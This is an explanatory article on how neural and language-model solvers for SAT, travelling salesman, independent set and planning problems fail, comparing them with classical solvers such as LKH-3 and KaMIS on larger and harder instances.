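# How learned solvers fail on hard problem instances, and when AI planning can be trusted

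## Hard problems, learned solvers and kinds of failure

Many practical tasks require choosing one arrangement from an enormous number, such as the order in which a van visits its customers, the crew for each flight, or the moves that bring a load to the right shelf in a warehouse. Mathematicians call these combinatorial problems, and for many of the important ones nobody knows a method that is both fast and correct on every case. The established tools are classical solvers, which are algorithms designed by hand. Some are exact, meaning that given enough time they return a best possible answer or prove that no answer exists. Others are heuristics, which give up that guarantee to run faster.

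A learned solver gets its answers from a trained neural network. The idea goes back at least to 1985, when John Hopfield and David Tank applied a neural network to small routing problems, but their network started from scratch on every case. Modern learned solvers train in advance, often on millions of examples, and then answer new cases quickly. A language model also counts as a learned solver if someone asks it to fill in a timetable and uses its answer.

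Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, argue for learned solvers with the example of a visitor who wants the shortest walk around the posters at a conference. Complexity theory describes the worst case, which this visitor probably doesn't face. The posters are likely to stand in a regular layout, so the visitor only needs an algorithm that works on similar layouts, and a network might learn one from examples. But training on those examples doesn't ensure that the network will work on other layouts. Whether anyone can rely on it then depends on how often unusual cases occur and whether anyone would notice a bad answer when they do.

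### Three hard problems

An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one map of cities or one formula. Theorists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows no quicker than a fixed power of the instance's size, such as the square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

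Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, was the first problem proved to be this hard. A SAT instance is a logical formula over variables that are each true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and the formula is made of clauses, which are groups of literals joined by "or". The question is whether some choice of values for the variables, called an assignment, makes every clause true. In 3-SAT, each clause has exactly three literals. Engineers translate circuit verification, software testing and planning into SAT, so a good SAT solver is useful far outside logic.

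The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city in a given set once. With 20 cities, there are already about 60 quadrillion possible tours. The maximum independent set problem is about graphs, which are collections of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. The goal is to find the largest set of nodes, no two of which are joined by an edge. If the nodes are jobs, and an edge joins two jobs that need the same machine at the same hour, the solution is the largest set of jobs that can all go ahead.

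Nobody has proved that these problems lack a fast method. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the chance that no fast method exists at 96% (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case, so textbooks that say this are out of date. "Hard" now means only that no polynomial-time method is known and that most experts expect none.

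If they are right, a network that answers after a modest, bounded amount of computation must fail on infinitely many instances, however good its training was. The same is true of a language model with a reasonable cap on the length of its output, because both are fast methods. The argument doesn't show where those instances lie or how rare they are in practice. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) points out that classical SAT solvers handle practical formulas with millions of variables, so size alone does not make an instance hard. Among random formulas, the hard ones cluster around a particular ratio of clauses to variables, called the satisfiability threshold.

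### A formula worked by hand

Take three variables, *a*, *b* and *c*, and seven clauses:

1. *a* or *b* or *c*
2. *a* or *b* or not *c*
3. *a* or not *b* or *c*
4. *a* or not *b* or not *c*
5. not *a* or *b* or *c*
6. not *a* or *b* or not *c*
7. not *a* or not *b* or *c*

If somebody proposes that all three variables are true, we can check the proposal by looking for one true literal in each clause. Clauses 1 to 4 hold because of *a*, clauses 5 and 6 because of *b*, and clause 7 because of *c*. This check takes seven steps, and a longer formula would take proportionally more.

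Adding an eighth clause, "not *a* or not *b* or not *c*", rules out the proposed assignment. To prove that the formula now has no solution, a solver must also rule out the other seven. If *a* is false, clauses 1 to 4 reduce to "*b* or *c*", "*b* or not *c*", "not *b* or *c*" and "not *b* or not *c*". If *b* is also false, the first two require *c* to be both true and false. If *b* is true, the last two do. If *a* is true, clauses 5 to 8 lead to the same two contradictions. Together, these four contradictions rule out all eight assignments.

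The extra work is trivial here, but a formula with 20 variables has more than a million possible assignments, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Splitting into cases and following forced values, as above, greatly reduces the number to check on many formulas, but nobody knows a way to keep the work small on all of them. A satisfying assignment is always short evidence for a "yes", but no one has found comparably short evidence for every "no".

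The same formula shows how one hard problem can be turned into another. Each clause becomes a triangle of three nodes, one per literal, and an edge joins every node for *a* to every node for not *a*, with the same done for *b* and *c*. An independent set can include at most one node from each triangle and never both a literal and its opposite, so an independent set with a node from every triangle gives a satisfying assignment. The eight-clause formula produces a graph of 24 nodes whose largest independent set has seven. A solver that returned those seven would have found the best answer, but the seven nodes alone don't show that eight is impossible. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) used a similar translation to test language models. It turned formulas into instances of vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge; the nodes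 left over form a maximum independent set.

### Planning

In classical planning, a task consists of an initial state, the available actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that currently hold. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the list. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain it with a small delivery problem in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A domain file defines the kinds of object, the relations between them and the actions. The action "drive", for example, requires a truck to be in one city and a second city to be connected to it. Its effect is that the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first. A task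 file describes the specific problem, here a truck in Paris with a package to deliver to London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. In this setting, which they call satisficing planning, any valid plan will do, and a program called a validator can execute a plan step by step to check whether it works.

Deciding whether a task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, at least when the task lists its facts one by one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it has to run. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as any problem in the class, which contains all of NP, so planning is at least as hard as SAT. One source of the extra difficulty is the length of plans. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs can be described on a page, but its shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A plan can be so much longer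 than its task that even checking it takes a long time, whereas a SAT assignment is never longer than the formula's list of variables.

### How three learned solvers arrive at an answer

NeuroSAT, built by Selsam and colleagues, is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes by repeatedly passing messages between neighbouring nodes of a graph. It represents a formula as a graph with one node per literal and one per clause. One type of edge connects each clause to its literals, and another connects each literal to its opposite. The eight-clause formula above would give six literal nodes and eight clause nodes. Every node carries a list of 128 numbers. In each round, the clauses first update their numbers using messages from their literals, and then the literals update theirs using messages from their clauses and their opposites. After 26 rounds, the number used in training, a small network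 converts each literal's numbers into a vote, and the average vote determines whether NeuroSAT predicts that the formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

The training formulas had 10 to 40 variables and came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed only in the sign of a single literal. (Changing "not *a*" to "*a*" in clause 8 would make the formula above satisfiable.) The network's only feedback on each formula was one bit, the correct verdict. To the surprise of Selsam and colleagues, it learned a kind of search. On a satisfiable formula, the votes weakly favour "unsatisfiable" for several rounds, and then nearly all of them change to a confident "satisfiable". At that point the literals' numbers form two clusters, and one of the two ways of labelling one cluster true and the other false usually gives a satisfying assignment.

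Messages in a graph neural network (GNN) travel only one edge at a time. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (Skenderi, 2025) argues that this limits solvers most on formulas with many clauses per variable, because the graphs of these formulas have bottlenecks where information about many distant nodes must pass through a single edge into a fixed-length list of numbers.

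In the routing network of Kool and colleagues, an encoder turns each city's coordinates into a list of 128 numbers that also reflects where the other cities are. A decoder then builds the tour one city at a time. At each step it scores every city based on the first city, the latest city and a summary of the whole map. A mask sets the score of each city already on the tour to minus infinity, so no city can appear twice. The solver converts the remaining scores into probabilities, then either takes the most probable city at every step (greedy decoding) or draws many complete tours at random from these probabilities and keeps the shortest. The decoder cannot undo a choice, so if the fifth city was a mistake, later choices can only limit the damage.

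*GELD* (2025) describes this step-by-step construction as the common way to build neural solvers for the travelling salesman problem, and *Geometric Self-Supervised Pre-training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still uses a decoder of the same type. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020) compares step-by-step construction with the main alternative, which scores all possible links between cities at once. The alternative is faster, but it does not account for the order in which a tour visits the cities.

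A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. The best-documented recipe for training one comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Stronger models have since replaced R1, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) noted that the makers of R1's main rivals had not disclosed how they built theirs. To train the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 16 attempts at each question. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer and the layout were correct, not on the quality of the reasoning. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. As training went on, the working grew longer, and the model began to re-check its steps and try other approaches.

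Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, read R1's working on 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables. They found most of the steps of a classical solver: choosing a variable that occurs often, working out the values this forces, detecting a contradiction, and going back to the choice that caused it. Unlike the routing network, R1 can undo a decision. But its only record of its decisions is the text it writes, and nothing outside that text keeps the record accurate. In some cases R1 considered only 47 of 48 clauses, or continued to treat a variable as fixed after backtracking had freed it.

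### Complete solvers and local search

A complete solver is one that, given enough time, finds a solution or proves that there is none. Modern complete SAT solvers alternate between guessing a value and propagating its consequences, and they learn from each contradiction. On the eight-clause formula, such a solver might guess that *a* and *b* are both false. Clause 1 then forces *c* to be true, and clause 2 fails. The solver traces the failure to its two guesses and records a new clause, "*a* or *b*", which rules out that combination. With *a* still false, the new clause forces *b* to be true, clauses 3 and 4 conflict, and the solver learns that *a* must be true. After two more contradictions, it has proved that the formula has no solution. The learned clauses also form a certificate, which is extra output that a simple program can use to confirm the result.

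None of the learned solvers above has bookkeeping of this kind. They are closer to local search, a family of classical heuristics that start from a complete candidate and improve it by small changes. For a tour, a typical change removes two links and reconnects the pieces the other way round if that makes the tour shorter. For a formula, it flips the value of one variable to try to satisfy more clauses. Local search can be very effective at finding solutions, but it can't prove that none exist. Every assignment to the eight-clause formula violates exactly one clause, so local search would go from one assignment to another forever. NeuroSAT behaves much the same way on an unsatisfiable formula. Selsam and colleagues describe it as searching for a satisfying assignment indefinitely and unsystematically.

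Different training data can partly change this. Selsam and colleagues trained a second copy of the network on formulas in which every unsatisfiable instance contained one of three small, fixed contradictions. This copy classified its test formulas without error and gave its "unsatisfiable" verdicts with high confidence. But they saw no evidence that it had learned to prove anything, and as far as they could tell, it had memorised the three contradictions.

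### Four kinds of bad answer

A solver can let its user down in four ways.

| Kind of bad answer | Example | What brings it to light |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks a constraint | A plan that unloads a package before loading it | Checking the answer against the rules |
| It is valid but far from the best | A tour a fifth longer than necessary | A better tour, or proof of how short a tour could be |
| It wrongly denies that a solution exists | "Unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula | A solution from some other source |
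| It does not come in time | A solver still running at the deadline | The clock |

A silent failure is a wrong or poor answer that looks good and that no check in the system flags. Whether a failure is silent depends on the system as well as the solver, so the same wrong answer may go unflagged in one company's software and trigger an alarm in another's.

Running out of time is the only failure that is always obvious, unless the surrounding software hides it. A program that records every timeout as "no feasible schedule" can report that no schedule exists when the solver only needed more time.

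For most problems, checking a solution for broken constraints takes little computation, so violations go unnoticed only when nobody checks. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan from a language model through a validator and discarded the ones that failed. Some solvers prevent certain violations by design, as the routing network's mask does with repeated visits. But Kool and colleagues say that many practical problems have constraints that simple masking can't enforce. With delivery windows, for example, each stop may be allowed when the solver picks it, but the van may still be unable to reach the last customer before closing time.

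A poor but valid solution looks no different from a good one. The usual measure of quality is the optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution is worse than the best possible one. On maps of 100 cities, the network of Kool and colleagues had an average gap of 4.53% with greedy decoding, and keeping the shortest of 1,280 sampled tours reduced it to 2.26%. They could calculate these gaps because exact solvers had supplied the optimal tours. A dispatcher who has only the network's tour sees a list of stops and a total distance, and both would look just as plausible if the gap were 30%. A low average gap also doesn't guarantee that a particular route is good, since the average can hide a few very bad ones.

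A wrong "unsatisfiable" verdict is worse than a wrong "satisfiable" one, because it comes with nothing to check, whereas a wrong "satisfiable" is exposed as soon as someone asks for the assignment. On 40-variable formulas, NeuroSAT gave the right verdict for 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. The formulas came in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, so about 22% of its "unsatisfiable" verdicts were wrong. Its confidence didn't help identify the wrong ones, because it was low for "unsatisfiable" verdicts whether they were right or wrong.

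A reasoning model's claim that no solution exists is more persuasive because it follows pages of sensible working. In one case from Hazra and colleagues, R1 was given a satisfiable formula with 10 variables, which has only 1,024 possible assignments. It backtracked several times but left part of the search tree unexplored. It then wrote, "It seems that every path I try leads to a contradiction," and concluded that the formula had no solution. R1's training offered little protection against this mistake, because a correct answer of "unsatisfiable" earned the same reward whether or not the search was finished. To find the mistake, a reader would have had to notice the missing branch or solve the formula independently.

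## Comparing with classical solvers, and on larger instances than those trained on

A poor but valid answer looks like a good one, so the first test of a learned solver is to compare it with classical solvers on the same instances, and then on instances larger than those it was trained on. These comparisons require no theory, and they have overturned several published claims.

### How to make the comparison fair

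The comparison needs two classical solvers. One should be the simplest method anyone would try, such as a greedy algorithm, which makes whichever choice looks best at the moment and never revisits it. If a network can't beat that, training it has given no advantage. The other should be the best solver available. For the travelling salesman problem, this is usually LKH-3, a local search program by Keld Helsgaun. For the maximum independent set problem, it is KaMIS, which alternates between greedy choices, local search and rules that shrink the graph.

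Every solver should get the same time per instance, and the classical ones should also run in their fast settings. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *FrontierCO*, a benchmark of large and realistic instances, that evaluations often skip this, which makes networks look fast. On a standard map of 1,002 cities, LKH-3 in a fast setting took 0.2 seconds and had an optimality gap of 0.70%. The three networks in the same test took 3 to 27 seconds, with gaps of 0.82% to 17.02%.

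Training time counts too. If a network trains for 96 hours and then saves ten seconds per instance, it has to solve about 35,000 instances to make up the training time. A parcel company might solve that many in a month, but a school that makes one timetable a year never will. If the network needs retraining for each new instance size, each retraining adds more time to make up.

A comparison should report the gap for each size separately, with the worst cases beside the average. In their fast-setting test, Feng and colleagues ran DIFUSCO, a diffusion network that builds a tour by refining a noisy proposal over many passes, on eleven maps. Its average gap works out at 17.7%, but the gap was between 3% and 5% on four maps and between 28% and 34% on five. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a map of 15,112 cities was in the low-gap group and one of 1,400 cities was in the high-gap group.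 LKH-3's worst gap on the same maps was 2.25%.

### The independent set dispute

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, reported a GNN that performed as well as existing solvers or better, on problems with up to millions of variables. Their method gives each node *i* of a graph a number *xᵢ* between 0 and 1, which stands for how firmly the node belongs to the solution. For the maximum independent set problem, training lowers the quantity

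−(sum of *xᵢ* over all nodes) + *P* × (sum of *xᵢxⱼ* over all edges).

The first part rewards including nodes, and the second adds a penalty *P* for every edge with both ends in the set. Once training ends, the solver rounds each number to 0 or 1. Like Hopfield and Tank's 1985 network, it starts from scratch on each graph, so its solving time includes training.

For independent sets, the only classical algorithm in the comparison was a slow one with a theoretical guarantee, whose run time grew almost as the cube of the number of nodes. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, tried a greedy algorithm. It adds the node with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, deletes that node and its neighbours, and repeats until no nodes are left. They tested it on random graphs where every node had three neighbours or every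 node had five. With five neighbours, the greedy algorithm's sets were 6% larger than the GNN's. On graphs of a million nodes, the greedy algorithm, running on a laptop, was more than 10,000 times faster than the GNN.

In *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, Boettcher (2022) reached a similar conclusion about Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The baseline is a very simple solver that repeatedly picks a random node that would improve the division by changing sides, moves it, and stops when no such node remains. The GNN was barely better than this. Letting the search continue for another five moves per node reduced its error to about 6%, while the GNN's was above 15%.

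The size of these errors depends on the baseline. In a graph where every node has three neighbours, a random division cuts half the edges, or 0.75 per node. The GNN cut about 1.28 per node, so a random division would achieve more than half its score. Boettcher measured only the improvement over a random division, and complained that the original paper had used weak theoretical bounds as its reference and plots in which all the methods looked alike. The paper had also left out both the best solvers from other fields and the trivial ones.

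Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in their *Reply to* Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, switched to a newer type of network layer and raised the penalty *P* from 2 to 10. On graphs with three neighbours per node, the GNN then matched the greedy algorithm, with both at about 94.7% of a theoretical upper bound. On graphs with five neighbours per node, it still did slightly worse. They also rewrote a slow final check for broken constraints, after which the GNN's total time grew as roughly the 0.8th power of the number of nodes, compared with the 1.15th power for the greedy algorithm. These exponents describe how the times grow, not which solver is faster on a given graph. Their *Reply to* Boettcher (2023) reports that the new layers raised the GNN's Max-Cut result from 1.28 to 1.337 cut edges per node. This was a gain of 4.5% in the raw count and 10.8% on Boettcher's measure, and it left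 the GNN about 2% behind the extended greedy search.

Schuetz and colleagues also objected more broadly that both critics had chosen sparse graphs, where greedy algorithms do well. They say their later work on graph colouring shows neural networks outperforming these algorithms on dense graphs. They add that random graphs of this type lack the highly connected hubs of real-world networks, and that they never claimed to beat every heuristic.

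The repairs improved the network, but only to what Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi regard as the minimum for taking a new solver seriously. Simulated annealing, a decades-old standard method, reaches 98.4% of the same upper bound on the three-neighbour graphs, and a calculation from statistical physics puts the true optimum at about 99.0%. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi infer that these graphs are easy and that tests should use graphs with 20 or 100 neighbours per node. Their point about density was fair in 2023, when nobody had varied density systematically for the newer networks.

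### A search that worked without its network

Learned solvers often contain classical parts, so a good result doesn't show that the network helped. Li, Chen and Koltun (2018), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Networks and Guided Tree Search*, trained a GNN to estimate how likely each node is to belong to a maximum independent set. The GNN produces 32 sets of estimates for each graph, because a graph can have many equally good solutions and a single set of estimates would mix them together. A search procedure keeps a queue of partial solutions and uses the estimates to extend them. The solver also uses two classical methods, reduction rules to shrink the graph beforehand and local search to improve the finished solutions.

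Li and colleagues trained a learned solver on 38,000 graphs they had made from SAT formulas, each with about 1,200 nodes. They reported that it solved every formula in the matching test set, performed on par with highly tuned classical solvers, and generalized to social networks with 100,000 nodes.

Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, rebuilt the solver and replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. On 500 graphs made from SAT formulas, the average set had 426.48 nodes with random numbers and 426.25 with the trained network. The random version also used two extra search settings, so this small difference doesn't show that random numbers work better. The solver's performance came from its classical tools, the reduction rules and local search. With both switched off, the solver with the trained network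 completed a solution for only 2 of the 500 graphs within 30 seconds.

The same substitution can show that a network helps. Böther and colleagues found that in another solver, Learning What to Defer (LwD), the network was responsible for the quality of the answers. Feng and colleagues compared DIFUSCO with 2-opt, the local search on pairs of links that DIFUSCO uses to improve its tours. On maps of 1,002 to 18,512 cities, 2-opt alone had an average gap of 20.09%, and adding the network cut this to 4.19%. LKH-3's gap was 0.03%. So the network greatly improved a weak heuristic, but someone choosing a solver would still choose LKH-3.

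### Newer networks against KaMIS

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, repeated the independent set comparison with newer solvers and varied both the size and density of the graphs. The conditions favoured the learned solvers. For each kind of graph, a network could train for up to 96 hours on a powerful GPU, the usual hardware for neural networks, using 4,000 examples from the same random generator as the test graphs. KaMIS ran on one thread of an ordinary processor for at most 24 hours. The table shows how much smaller each solver's sets were than KaMIS's, averaged over eight graphs. LTFT adds one node at a time with a trained network, LwD adds several at a time, and DIFUSCO proposes the whole set at once.

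| Random graphs | Greedy | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes, 10 neighbours on average | 4.1% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 nodes, 10 neighbours | 4.1% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 nodes, 100 neighbours | 9.0% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 16.9% |
| 3,000 nodes, 100 neighbours | 8.9% | 5.3% | 8.7% | 14.9% |

The learned solvers fall further behind as the graphs become larger or denser. Schuetz and colleagues expected density to have the opposite effect, but Wu and colleagues did not test the Schuetz network. iSCO, a sampling method that runs on a GPU but learns nothing, came within 0.2% of KaMIS on the graphs in the third row, so the hardware does not explain the result. None of the learned solvers could complete training on graphs above 3,000 nodes within the limits, while KaMIS handled graphs with a million nodes.

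A solver's rank on one type of graph is a poor predictor of its rank on another. LwD was the best of the learned solvers on these random graphs. It was the worst on a set of graphs with 800 to 1,200 nodes, built to make large independent sets hard to find, where its sets were 24% smaller than those of KaMIS. All the learned solvers did worse than the greedy algorithm on that set. On graphs from Reddit discussions and scientific collaborations, nearly every method did equally well, because the graphs were easy. Someone with similar graphs would lose little quality by using a network, but would gain nothing from training one.

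Transferring a solver to a kind of graph it hasn't been tested on can work very badly, as it did for DiffUCO, another diffusion solver. Wu and colleagues could not train DiffUCO directly for some graphs, so they used a version trained on graphs with other settings. It did tolerably on random graphs of 1,000 nodes with 100 neighbours each, where its sets were about 5% smaller than those of KaMIS. On graphs of 1,000 nodes that had hubs, its sets averaged 56 nodes, compared with 108 for the greedy algorithm and 117 for KaMIS.

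To find out why the learned solvers lose, Wu and colleagues compared their choices with those of the greedy algorithm. After days of training, LTFT had learned roughly the greedy rule. On random graphs with 30 or more neighbours per node, it took a node with the fewest remaining neighbours in over 85% of its steps at all but one of the sizes tested.

Most of the other solvers don't build their sets one node at a time, so Wu and colleagues devised a way to order any finished set, which they call serialization. They repeatedly take the member of the set with the fewest neighbours in the graph, record whether any node outside the set has fewer, and delete the member and its neighbours. The record shows how often the solution agrees with the greedy rule at each stage. The sets from KaMIS and iSCO often depart from the rule in the first third and follow it closely afterwards, as do LwD's. DIFUSCO's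 sets rarely agree with the rule at any stage.

This suggests that the greedy rule is short-sighted at the start, when a choice affects everything that follows, and nearly right towards the end. LTFT follows the rule too early and can't undo its choices, while DIFUSCO misses easy gains near the end. A further experiment fits this reading. On graphs of 3,000 nodes with 30 neighbours each, local search, which can pick up easy gains, added about 29 nodes to DIFUSCO's sets and less than one to LwD's. Even with local search, DIFUSCO's sets averaged 443 nodes, compared with 452 for the plain greedy algorithm and 493 for KaMIS. The pattern is still a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that training a network to follow the pattern would close the gap.

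On dense graphs of the sizes Wu and colleagues tested, KaMIS consistently exceeded a theoretical benchmark for fast algorithms by at least 20%. The benchmark comes from very large random graphs with many neighbours per node, where no known fast algorithm finds independent sets much more than half the size of the largest one. It has little bearing on graphs of a practical size, so it does little to explain the networks' results on dense graphs.

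### Routing networks on larger maps

In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chaitanya Joshi and colleagues found that their networks, trained on small maps, lost accuracy on larger ones, and that training from scratch on large maps needed too many examples to be practical. *On Size and Hardness Generalization in Unsupervised Learning* (Min and Gomes, 2024) includes an earlier network by Joshi, from 2019, as a baseline and reports average gaps of 59% on maps of 200 cities, 80% on 500 and 110% on 1,000. The network of Kool and colleagues, whose gap was between 2% and 5% on maps of 100 cities, had gaps of 6%, 18% and 29% at those sizes.

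A gap of 29% is more than twice that of random insertion, which takes the cities in random order and puts each one wherever it lengthens the tour least. Random insertion needs less than a second for 1,000 cities and has a gap of 12.9%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that figure in *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems*. They measured gaps relative to LKH-3's tours because their maps had up to 100,000 cities, and nobody knows the best tours for maps that large. In the table, LEHD is a network trained on maps of 100 cities, and POMO is a successor to the network of Kool and colleagues.

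| Solver | 1,000 cities | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 12.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| POMO | 40.6% | 72.1% | out of memory | out of memory |
| LEHD, with 1,000 rounds of rebuilding parts of the tour | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.5% | out of memory |
| LEHD, choosing among the 100 nearest cities | 4.5% | 12.8% | 17.4% | 121.4% |
| The same, with the nearest cities rescaled | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

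LEHD looks excellent at 1,000 cities, ten times its training size, but at 10,000 cities it barely beats random insertion, even after extensive repairs. A buyer who saw only the 1,000-city results would not expect this drop.

### Why small training maps are not enough

One cause is that cities are closer together in larger instances. When cities are placed at random in a square with sides of length 1, the average distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is about 0.05 with 100 cities and 0.005 with 10,000. A network trained on the smaller maps has rarely had to choose between cities so close together.

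The last two rows of the table isolate this cause. In both, LEHD is given only the 100 cities nearest to its current position, so it has as many choices as it had in training. But those cities form a tiny patch, often with an odd shape because the tour has already visited part of the area. In the last row, Chen and colleagues transform the patch to resemble a training map. With the same network, the gap at 100,000 cities falls from 121.4% to 3.2%.

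In many routing networks, each city gathers information from all the others using attention weights that add up to one, so adding cities can also dilute the weight on those that matter. Suppose a network trained on 100 cities gives one important neighbour 100 times the weight of any other city. That neighbour receives about 50% of the total. With 1,000 cities and the same preference, it receives about 9%, and the rest goes mostly to distant cities that hardly matter. Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, observed this kind of change in a standard network trained on 100 cities, which concentrated on close neighbours at that size but lost the preference at 1,000.

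The number of steps a solver takes can also limit it on larger instances. A GNN with 20 layers can carry information across at most 20 edges, however large the graph is. Diffusion solvers have a similar limit. The one that Davidovitch and colleagues build on uses a set number of passes and settles an equal share of the links in each. With ten passes, it settles 10 links at a time on a map of 100 cities and 1,000 at a time on a map of 10,000, and it scores each link without taking account of the others chosen in the same pass. Some networks can run for more steps than they did in training, as NeuroSAT can on larger formulas. Solvers that add one city at a time have the opposite problem, because they need more steps on larger maps. LEHD would have to run its network ten million times to produce one tour of the largest map in FrontierCO, and it did not finish within an hour.

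### Remedies for size

Of the remedies, rescaling, as in the table, has the clearest measured effect, and LEHD needs no retraining to use it. Chen and colleagues then had a language model write and improve the rescaling code. Another approach is to split a large map into small ones. GLOP, which does this, had a gap of 2.9% at 1,000 cities and 5.1% at 100,000 in Chen and colleagues' comparison, so its quality declined slowly as the maps grew.

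Min and Gomes instead trained on larger maps than they tested on. Their network marks promising links for each city, and a local search then builds the tour from them. Trained on 2,000 cities and tested on 1,000, it had a gap of 1.16%; trained on 400 and tested on 200, the gap was 0.06%. Much of this performance probably comes from the search. When the network marked 20 links per city, the marked links included every link of the optimal tours, but the search still had to find the right ones. Min and Gomes also found that training on harder kinds of map helped a network cope with other kinds. But training on larger maps only works for someone who knows in advance the largest size they will need and has the resources to train beyond it.

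Davidovitch and colleagues combine several remedies in their solver ResizeCO. They add a component that makes attention depend on each city's close surroundings, which preserves the preference for near neighbours when maps grow from 100 to 1,000 cities. After training on small maps with known solutions, ResizeCO continues training on maps of the target size without solutions, using a version of DeepSeek's training method for R1 that rewards short tours instead of correct answers. A fast local search on the GPU then improves the results. On maps of up to 10,000 cities, they report better tours than other learned solvers for any given run time. At short run times ResizeCO also beat the classical solvers they tested, which is useful when a dispatcher needs a route within seconds. They do not claim the same lead when the classical solvers have longer to run.

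Some users can avoid much of the problem because their instances resemble each other more than random maps do. A delivery firm, for example, serves many of the same addresses every week. In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) imitated this by fixing a list of 200 to 10,000 customers and drawing both training and test maps of 100 customers from it. The gap between the networks and the best classical heuristics narrowed, and in some cases the networks beat them. They argue that the main measure of a network's quality should be how well it fits its own distribution. That is reasonable for a firm with stable customers, but all the test maps drew on the same list as the training maps, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would perform when the firm opens a new district.

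### FrontierCO's large and realistic instances

Most of these tests used maps and graphs from random generators. Feng and colleagues collected instances of eight problems from competitions and public libraries, including a map of ten million cities and a graph of eight million nodes. They divided each problem's instances into an easy set, which classical solvers now handle well, and a hard set of large or awkwardly structured instances, many with no known best answer. Every solver had one hour per instance on one processor core, and the networks also had a GPU. The training data came from random generators, as is usual.

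They tested 16 solvers based on machine learning. Some are neural networks that run alone or inside a classical solver. Others use a language model to write a program for the problem, test it, and revise it, in one case over 64 rounds with OpenAI's o4-mini. The final program is an ordinary heuristic that runs without the language model. The table gives each solver's average gap on the hard sets. The gap is the difference between the solver's objective value and the best known one, divided by the larger of the two, so a tour twice as long as the best known has a gap of 50%. A run that returns no valid answer counts as 100%.

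| Problem (hard set) | Classical solver | Best network | Best program from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum independent set | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Smallest set of nodes that is next to all the others | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |
| Travelling salesman | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Delivery routes with limited loads | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| Placing facilities with limited capacity | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
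| Placing a fixed number of such facilities | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Cheapest network joining given points | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

The figures of 100% mean that the networks ran out of memory or time on every instance, which users would notice. LEHD's results on the easy travelling salesman maps are more troubling because valid but poor tours can go unnoticed. Its tours had an average gap of 10.23%, compared with a published gap of 0.72% on random maps of 1,000 cities. On the hard maps its average was 76.84%, but that figure combines poor tours with missing ones, so a buyer should ask for the two separately.

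On facility location problems, three networks that guide a classical solver's choices all scored 55.35%. Networks this different would be unlikely to get the same score to two decimal places if their guidance had affected the answers, so the score probably reflects the classical solver alone.

The best result for a network is in scheduling. L-RHO, which breaks a long schedule into overlapping parts with a network's help, came within about 1% of the best known schedules in roughly a minute. The classical solver did better but used its full hour, and Feng and colleagues don't say how it would have done in a minute. SIL, the newest routing network, also held up much better than LEHD. Its fast setting took 27 seconds for 1,002 cities and only 41 seconds for 18,512, though LKH-3 found a better tour of the larger map in 5 seconds.

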